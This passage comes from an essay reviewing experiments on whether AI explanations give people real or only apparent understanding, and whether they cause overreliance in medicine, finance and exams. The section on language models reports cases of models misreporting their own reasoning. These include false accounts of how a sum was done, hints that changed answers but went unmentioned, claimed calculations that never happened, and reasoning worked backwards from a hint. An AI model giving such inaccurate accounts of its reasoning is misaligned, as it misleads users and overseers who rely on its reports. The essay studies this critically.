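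The best explanation was a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation, which led people to the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 29% for a description of the agent's next move and 22.5% for a heatmap. But when people rated how well the explanations had helped them understand the goal, the scores were much closer, at 3.56 out of 5 for the video, 3.50 for the next move and 3.23 for the heatmap. People shown heatmaps were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those 188 were correct.

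The explanations probably caused much of this confidence. Towers and colleagues used each picture with all four goals, so the picture alone gave no clue to the answer, and people who saw only the picture might well have realised they were guessing. But the study didn't test anyone this way, and such people might have been confident anyway, for instance because they assumed any player would try to survive.

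Of the seven experiments on AI systems described here, only the one by Chromik and colleagues both tested people's understanding and found that an explanation raised their own ratings of it. Eiband and colleagues found a larger rise in ratings, but their groups were very small and they didn't test understanding. Towers and colleagues found that people were far too confident, but didn't show that they would have been less confident without an explanation. The pension and chess studies found no sign that placebic explanations made people feel better prepared, though in the pension study this may be because people had already seen their mistakes. Nourani and colleagues and Röber and colleagues measured other things.

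These experiments therefore provide some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that explanations of AI systems cause ersatz understanding. Chromik and colleagues could have come closer to settling this by giving the eight questions to a second group who had seen only the predictions. It is much better established that people's ratings are a poor guide to which explanations have taught them something.

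## Does a language model's account of its reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Unlike SHAP values and heatmaps, a language model can explain itself in ordinary first-person sentences. If a loan officer asks a chatbot why it advised against a loan, it might reply, "I was concerned about the two missed payments." This sounds like a colleague giving her reasons, and people normally assume that a colleague knows roughly what she was thinking.

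Such accounts seem especially likely to give people ersatz understanding. Anyone can read them without training, and the officer can ask follow-up questions, which a chatbot nearly always answers. People often discover that they don't understand something when they get stuck, which may never happen to someone who can always get another plausible answer.

Explanations that a chatbot writes after its answer need separate treatment from reasoning text, because only reasoning text can influence the answer.

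### Explanations written after the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model ran two calculations in parallel instead of using this method, which children learn at school. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other calculated the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them by a separate process.

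Someone who reads the model's explanation learns a correct way to add, but also gets a false idea of how the model does it. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so she might expect the model to add two 30-digit numbers in one go as reliably as it adds shorter ones, but the two parallel calculations give her no reason to expect this.

The evidence about the model's internal workings is itself indirect. Lindsey and colleagues trace the steps of a more interpretable replacement model that imperfectly imitates the original, so their account is also a kind of surrogate explanation. But they test such accounts on the real model. In one case, the model used the same "6 plus 9" component to complete the date of a journal article as 1995. When they swapped in the "9 plus 9" component, the date changed to 1998, as their account predicted. They say the method gives satisfying insight for only about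 a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The addition example therefore shows that a model's explanation of its reasoning can be wrong, but not how often it is.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that explanations written on request are never explanations of the model. When a user asks for one, the software runs the model again on a longer text, and the model predicts more words without looking up its weights or the calculations behind its first answer. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the output they are supposed to explain. He says that asking for the answer and the explanation in one message may change the answer but doesn't solve the problem.

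Sarkar thinks such a text can't reflect the original calculation if the model has no information about that calculation. But it is doubtful that the model lacks this information. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, point out that a language model recreates exactly the same internal states whenever it processes the same text. The states that led to the answer are therefore present again while the model writes its explanation. Whether they affect the explanation has to be tested by experiment, and in the addition example they apparently didn't affect it enough to make it reflect the calculation.

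Sarkar's main example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. He was asking for confirmation, not an explanation, but he still treated the model's second output as a check on its first, which is the mistake that worries Sarkar.

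Sarkar still thinks these texts can prompt people to think critically. He suggests that a chatbot should say it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. The loan officer could check these arguments against the applicant's file, whether or not they had played any part in the chatbot's recommendation. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula usually needs to understand the formula, not the model. This seems right, though Sarkar didn't test whether people who saw the disclaimer would stop reading the arguments as an account of how the model reached its answer.

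### Reasoning text written before the answer

Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard while her memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. The writing matters because it is her only record of her earlier work. But she may do several calculations in her head and write down only the result, or use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread. Reasoning text can likewise help a model produce an answer without showing how the model reached it.

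Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found a sharp difference between reasoning text and later explanations. They asked three models for 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and for each list picked an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning text, written as if by the model, saying, for example, that it must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. The insertion reduced how often the models included the chosen item from over 99% of the time to between 8% and 26%, depending on the model.

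Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. The replies included the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases. Other replies contained unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. Milder inserted reasons, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, appeared in 14% to 71% of cases.

The reasoning text showed the real cause of the omission, but the models usually gave a false one when asked about it afterwards. The results for hatred of humans probably exaggerate the problem, because developers train models not to express it. But even when the real reason was milder, two of the three models gave it in about a third of cases or fewer.

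### Can readers tell which steps matter?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell how a model uses its own reasoning text. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 easy school maths problems, and split the reasoning text into sentences, or steps. To find out whether one step influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier step, kept everything else, and had the model write the later step again. If M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) is the step that model M writes after question q and steps s₁ to sₜ₋₁, then step c influences step t when

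M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀) differ in meaning.

The models always chose the most likely next word, so a difference couldn't be due to chance. Another AI model judged whether the two versions meant the same thing, and Levy and colleagues kept only the clear cases.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to a target step, and four earlier steps, exactly one of which was influential. As a hint, it also showed how the target step would have begun without the influential step.

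In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in total. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- **A:** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B:** a sentence that restates the problem, including the length of each sprint (60 m)
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

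The right answer is C, although it seems to add nothing. Without C, the model starts writing questions about what it should find first. B looks like the obvious answer because it contains the 60 metres, but the model still writes that each sprint is 60 metres when B is missing.

People got 29% of the questions right on average, when guessing would have given 25%. The best score was 48%. People with a scientific background, a master's degree or some familiarity with reasoning text did no better than the others, and neither did people who expected to do well. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

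People often agreed with each other. On 25 of the questions, at least half chose the same option, but that option was right only 40% of the time, according to the paper's introduction and results section. The abstract gives 42%, but 42% of 25 isn't a whole number of questions, so 40% is presumably correct.

The average was 29%, but the results differed greatly between the models. People got 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1 right, but only 20.9% of those about Qwen3-32B. They could apparently tell something about how DeepSeek-R1 used its text, while Qwen's text led them to pick the wrong steps.

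### Is deletion a fair test?

Someone who chooses B in the sprint question may not have misunderstood much. When B is missing, the model can still get the 60 metres from the problem itself. Deletion therefore tests whether the model needed a step, given the rest of the text, not whether it used the step. If two steps contain the same number, deleting either one may make no difference, even if the model uses both.

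Levy and colleagues also measured the effect on a later sentence rather than on the final answer. The model would probably have reached 540 metres with or without C, since both models solved all the problems. Most readers care more about why a model gave its answer than about why it made a particular remark along the way.

The test was lenient in other respects. People had to find only one influential step, the wrong options had no influence, and they were given a hint. Some influential steps were also the ones a reader would expect. In a problem about a dance class, most people correctly saw that the model wrote "Let me calculate 25% of 16" because it had worked out that 16 students remained.

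The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting how a change to the reasoning text would affect what comes next. Making such predictions is a fairly specialised part of functional understanding. The experiment doesn't establish that the text gave people ersatz understanding, because Levy and colleagues didn't compare how well people thought they understood the models when they had the text and when they didn't.

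Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid some of these problems by measuring each step's effect on the final answer. They stop the model before and after a step, let it finish many times from each point, and count how often it reaches its original answer:

importance of a step = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it)

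In one long attempt at a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first self-check left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged. The second exposed a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues say the two look equally important from the text alone. A careful reader might suspect that the second mattered more because it is more specific, but she could hardly guess how much more.

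They then had AI models try to pick out the important steps by reading the text. This is hard partly because only about 2% of steps in their main tests changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. The best AI judge without special training did better than guessing, but scored only a ninth to a sixth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped a lot when the model's final answer was wrong, bringing the judges to about half of that maximum, but when the answer was right they mostly reached only 10% to 20% of it. This may be because obvious mistakes are easier to spot than good ideas.

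These judges were not people, and most of the reasoning came from small models. The measure also counts a calculation as unimportant if the model would get it right on every attempt, even if the answer logically depends on it. Still, deletion can't entirely explain the poor results in the first experiment, because the text also reveals only part of what matters to the final answer.

### Tests with planted hints

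Researchers have more often tested reasoning text by planting a hint in the question, such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning text never mentions it, the text has omitted a real cause. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that such hints could change models' answers without being mentioned in their reasoning text. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

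Young ran similar tests on 12 models whose weights are public and found a much wider range, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who sees only the answer, as users of many commercial systems do, will miss most of these admissions.

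The percentages depend on how researchers define acknowledging a hint. When Young earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Planted hints may also make reasoning text look worse than it usually is, because a strong hint can determine the answer before the model writes anything. Du and colleagues gave a small model questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute. At least one step mattered to the answer in 58% of its reasoning texts without a hint, but in only 15% with one.

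### When a model has to write things down

The best argument for trusting reasoning text is that a model sometimes can't solve a problem without it. If the model has to write down an intermediate result to use it later, the text must contain that result in some form. Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues, among others, which found that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model can't do well without it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research with a similar result, in which answers depended more on the text when problems required more computation and when models were trained specifically for reasoning.

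Du and colleagues' results fit this. The reasoning text almost always contained at least one step that changed the probability of the final answer on hard competition problems, but less often on easy school problems. Levy and colleagues took their questions from the same collection of easy problems, so their participants read text that the models may hardly have needed. Levy and colleagues expect people to do badly on other material too, but they didn't test this.

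Difficulty alone doesn't make reasoning text faithful, though. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required Claude to find the square root of 0.64. Its reasoning text was faithful, and researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead there. Reasoning text seems most trustworthy when the model has to write out its steps to solve a problem and is able to solve it that way.

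This range also shifts as models improve. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* argues that a weak model may depend on its text more than a strong one, which can do more of the reasoning internally. Du and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly because they were already likely to reach the right answer before writing their first step. Recommending a decision on an ordinary loan is probably more like an easy school problem than a competition problem, since a good model may need to write very little to do it. The loan officer would then have less reason to trust the model's written reasoning than a mathematician checking a long calculation would.

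### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

An explanation doesn't have to describe every internal step to be useful. If it gives someone functional understanding, she should be able to predict the model's answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most were descriptions of people, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the two cases in a pair usually differed in only one or two facts. A predictor saw a model's answer to the first case and had to guess its answer to the second, with and without the model's explanation of the first. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

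gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5/20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

Models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This is evidence against Sarkar's view that a model's explanation can't draw on anything beyond its output. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for other models' explanations, and the difference was smaller for the other four families. Most of the benefit could therefore come from any sensible rationale for the answer, even one written without access to the model's internal states.

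Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning every predictor that read them guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who believed the explanation would have confidently predicted that it would go straight on again.

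All the predictors were AI models, so these results don't show that people would benefit as much. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both AI and human predictors, who had to predict a model's answer to a slightly altered version of a yes/no question about general knowledge. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. For 28 human participants, who saw explanations written by the much older GPT-4, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

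Hong and Roth emphasise that explanations helped people as well as AI judges, but people became much more confident while hardly getting better at predicting the model, as we would expect if the explanations gave them ersatz understanding. Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. But some people abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

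The study was small, and participants rated their confidence in each prediction, not their understanding of the model. They also made predictions without explanations before making them with explanations, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice or from seeing the same questions again. A second group could have repeated the task without explanations to rule this out. Even so, Hong and Roth measured both confidence and accuracy, with and without explanations, which most earlier experiments on AI explanations did not.

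## Do explanations make people less critical of a system's advice?

A doctor or loan officer who became as overconfident as the people in Hong and Roth's experiment might stop questioning what a system advises.

Critical judgement here means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. People overrely on a system when they follow its wrong advice and underrely on it when they reject its right advice. A common cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information carefully (a definition quoted by Hatherley and colleagues).

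### Why agreement proves little

Suppose a system predicts whether 100 loan applicants will repay, and it is right about 80 of them. Two loan officers, Ana and Ben, each follow it 85 times:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed (of 80) | 80 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 5 | 17 |
| Errors caught | 15 | 3 |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 95 | 71 |

Ben follows 85% of the correct outputs and 85% of the wrong ones, so he would have done as well by overruling the system at random. He would have done better by always following it. A simple measure of critical judgement is

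gap = share of correct outputs followed − share of wrong outputs followed

Ana's gap is 100% − 25% = 75 points, and Ben's is zero.

Suppose both had followed the system only 75 times before they saw explanations. If Ana had followed 70 correct outputs and 5 wrong ones, the explanations stopped her from rejecting ten pieces of good advice. If Ben had followed 68 correct outputs and 7 wrong ones, the explanations led him to accept ten more errors. Agreement rose by the same amount in both cases.

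Users' accuracy can also be a misleading measure. When a system is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will usually make them more accurate, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

### How ersatz understanding could lead to overreliance

The worry about ersatz understanding is that it starts a chain of events:

1. An explanation makes a user think she knows why the system produced its output.
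2. This satisfies her, so she stops checking. Nguyen's idea that a feeling of clarity tells people to stop inquiring would explain this step.
3. She accepts an error that she would otherwise have caught.

But explanations could also cause overreliance without ersatz understanding. A user might take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Or she might treat the explanation as an argument about the case. If a program tells her that a mole has an irregular border, she may conclude that the mole is cancerous without forming any idea of how the program works.

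To test the whole chain, researchers would have to vary the explanation, compare how well people understand the system with how well they think they do, record whether they check its advice, and count the errors they accept. None of the experiments below does all of this, and most only vary the explanation and count the errors.

### Following good and bad advice alike

By 2020 several experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those experiments was usually more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Around 100 people in each group judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as words in the review that LIME had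 highlighted, or a researcher's short argument for the LSAT answer.

Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, for example, it was 89% without them and 88% with them. But explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, and less accurate on the beer reviews and LSAT questions it got wrong. They did not reduce accuracy on the book reviews it got wrong, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves and learned to distrust it.

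Bansal and colleagues also analysed what participants wrote about how they used the AI. Of the 138 who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. That fits the idea that people rarely check, but doesn't show that the explanations made them check less.

### Lay people and written explanations

Language models can now write a fluent justification for almost any answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI classifier, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. The help took one of four forms, and changed people's accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

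| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the answer alone, written explanations led people to follow about 5 more of every 100 correct outputs and 6 or 7 more of every 100 wrong ones. The increase for wrong outputs was statistically significant (p = .035).

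The trade publication DHInsights, in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), reported that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations. On average, though, people improved most with written explanations, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare answer, because the AI was right ten times out of twelve. If the effects in the table stayed the same size, written explanations would be worse than bare answers only when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

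A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations to fit the classifier's answers, so the explanations could not show how the classifier had reached those answers. They often relied on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present, but rarely on features that weren't there at all. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, which is a persuasive reason to someone who doesn't know how much asymmetry is normal.

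People were also poor at judging the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations helped them more than heatmaps or similar images, and this advantage was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a similar finding by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw a language model's responses one at a time found those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

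Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation may create an "illusion of understanding", but they didn't measure how well people thought they understood the classifier. The explanations might instead have convinced people that the mole was cancerous.

### Are doctors harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation came with it. In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

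This is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Without the AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have overrelied on it without changing her score. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

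The doctors were susceptible too. Xu and colleagues measured the share of doctors who made correct diagnoses only when the AI was right. Among doctors given written explanations, this share was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. The measure is crude, since each doctor saw only two or three wrong suggestions, but it suggests that expertise protects people less when they see the advice before forming their own judgment.

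### Heatmaps in a factory and a hospital

The best-known evidence in favour of explanations is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in photographs of circuit boards, and 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. All saw a score from an AI system, and about half also saw a heatmap. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of people's accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and on images without one. The heatmaps raised it by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 points in radiology.

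The two groups improved for different reasons:

| | Correct outputs followed | Wrong outputs overruled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 79.9 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 95.5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 30.1 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 32.9 |

The factory workers became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The radiologists mainly followed the system more, accepting more of its correct outputs and more of its errors, and the gap between those two acceptance rates barely changed.

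Senoner and colleagues nevertheless conclude in general terms that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. Hatherley and colleagues quote this as evidence that explanations help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, but the conclusion is true only of the factory workers.

The radiologists still made better decisions overall. Going by its reported accuracy, the system was wrong about only 5 of the 50 X-rays. At the rates in the table, a typical radiologist with a heatmap would follow about four more correct outputs and miss, on average, less than half an error more. The heatmaps therefore reduced underreliance a good deal and increased overreliance only slightly. If the system had been wrong half the time, the same rates would give almost no benefit.

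The two groups may have differed because the workers could check a heatmap more easily than the radiologists could. If it highlights an empty spot on a circuit board, a worker who knows the product can see at once whether a component is missing. A radiologist looking at a highlighted patch of lung still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the tasks differed in other ways too.

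Another study of specialists also found a modest benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether they caught more of the AI's errors or just followed more of its good advice.

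### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation (p = .04).

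Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses don't support their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with this reasoning. When GPT-4 gave little or no explanation, they followed 25.0% or 30.6% of its wrong diagnoses, depending on whether what it did write was correct.

Part of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But in cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the researchers found no significant benefit.

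The lists of five diagnoses were more worrying, because radiologists followed the first diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looked complete, so radiologists were less likely to think of a diagnosis that wasn't on it.

### Does feeling informed make people accept answers?

Palod and colleagues came closest to testing the whole chain from ersatz understanding to overreliance. They gave high school graduates eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The AI had answered four correctly and four wrongly, and participants earned a bonus for judging which were which. The 25 people in each of five groups saw different material with the answers:

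| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning text and one-sided explanations made people accept answers regardless of whether they were correct, and only arguments for and against helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support this. Reasoning text led people to accept many more correct answers and no more wrong ones, and every group given an explanation had a larger gap between its acceptance of correct and wrong answers than the group given none. One-sided explanations did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but only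 by about four answers in a hundred.

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, but only 56.5% of the reasoning texts. A different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they couldn't report how the first model had worked. The reasoning text was at least part of the process that produced the answer, though it might not have described that process faithfully. People therefore felt best informed by the explanations least connected to how the AI reached its answer, as we would expect from the idea of ersatz understanding.

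People also accepted more of the answers when they found the reasoning text helpful (86.7%) than when they didn't (35.6%). But they were worse at judging whether an answer was correct when they found the text helpful, and were right in 55.8% of cases compared with 66.7%.

However, feeling informed may not have caused people to accept the answers. Someone who already believes an answer may be more inclined to call its explanation helpful. The feeling was also of some use in judging answers, because most of those whose reasoning people found unhelpful were wrong. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants would struggle to check, so the experiment can't show whether a satisfying explanation makes people stop checking.

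### When people can check the answer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, they have no reason to check it and may as well trust the AI or do the task alone.

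In one experiment, people solved mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted route. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

- **Harder tasks.** In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route didn't reduce overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it did, because following a route is much less work than solving a maze of that size.
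- **Harder explanations.** Some people got the route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"). They overrelied as much as people who got no explanation.
- **Obvious errors.** In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion.
- **Higher rewards.** People overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

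The written directions were tedious to check, but people who received them didn't accept more errors than people who had only the suggestion. This is evidence against the view that every explanation makes people more trusting. But the directions didn't sound like reasons, so a fluent paragraph of medical or legal argument might still make people more trusting.

The researchers had programmed the suggestions and drawn the routes themselves, so there was no real AI system for participants to understand. Someone who sees a route pass through a wall knows the answer is wrong, but learns nothing about how any system works. An explanation can therefore make people more critical of advice without helping them understand what produced it.

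Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment with language models fits this. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations in the experiment made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources that people could check reduced overreliance. An explanation may only restate the answer with reasons attached, without giving readers anything to check it against.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5% of LSAT questions correctly with a language model's explanations, 55.5% with experts' explanations and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. People who read the language model's explanations followed more of the AI's correct answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones, though from fewer than half. They also rated these explanations most favourably, so explanations that people like don't necessarily mislead them.

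In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people worse at catching the AI's errors on LSAT questions. Yet an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader could have checked each step of an explanation against the text. Evidently, it is not enough that an explanation can be checked in principle; people also need the knowledge to check it, and checking has to take less effort than working out the answer themselves.

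Together, these experiments suggest that explanations make people more critical when they make an answer easy to verify, and less critical when they only make it sound well reasoned. Vasconcelos and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they varied the effort of checking while keeping the task the same. The differences between factory workers and radiologists, and between doctors and lay people, fit this pattern but could have other causes. In one exception, Palod and colleagues used exam problems that were very hard for participants to check, yet explanations still seemed to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

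### Does the damage last?

These experiments measured mistakes that people made during a task. A more serious possibility is that people who read plausible explanations every day gradually lose the habit or skill of checking, and then make worse judgements even without the system.

The experiments can't show whether this happens, because they didn't follow people beyond the task. Xu and colleagues had some participants decide with the AI's help and then look at the same image again with the advice hidden. These participants were about as accurate in the end as people who first decided on their own and then saw the advice. But this only tests whether advice has an effect shortly afterwards. The pension study by Shymanski and colleagues tested people without help after they had practised with explanations, but it measured how well they had learned a new task, not whether they had become less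 critical.

A study with a single session may overstate or understate the problem. Radiologists who use a system for years will discover some of its mistakes when patients return, and may learn when to distrust it. They may also see so many correct outputs with sensible explanations that they stop looking closely. Spitzer and colleagues call for studies that follow doctors over time.

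## Can anyone be held to account through an explanation that is not the real reason?

When a doctor or an official follows an AI system's bad advice, someone else usually suffers and may want those responsible to answer for the decision. Supporters of explainable AI often argue that explanations make it possible to hold them to account.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a government agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from fines to bad publicity. Bovens thinks that if no consequences were possible, the actor would only be providing information. He also does not count transparency as accountability, because an agency can publish all its records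 without having to answer to anyone in particular.

The forum bases its questions and judgement on the actor's explanation, so an error in it can affect everything that follows. A false explanation gets the causality wrong, and accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", according to the political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*.

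### A wrongly refused claim

Suppose Rosa claims housing benefit from an agency that uses a black box to detect fraud. Her claim is honest, but the agency refuses it because the model flags a four-month gap in her address history from when she was in hospital. The agency explains its refusals with a surrogate model fitted to past decisions, which uses earnings but not addresses. People with gaps in their address history often have irregular earnings too, so the surrogate imitates the black box quite well. Rosa works irregular shifts, so the agency writes to tell her that it refused her claim because of her irregular earnings.

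The agency's staff now look for a fault in the wrong place. They check Rosa's earnings against her tax records, find a match, and conclude that the system worked. If they reran the model with steady earnings, it would still refuse her, but they have no reason to try this while the explanation looks right.

Rosa appeals. She collects a year of payslips to show that her earnings, though irregular, never exceeded the limit for the benefit. She doesn't mention the hospital because she doesn't know it matters. Machine Learning for Science (2022) points out that using an explanation to object to a decision presupposes that the explanation is accurate.

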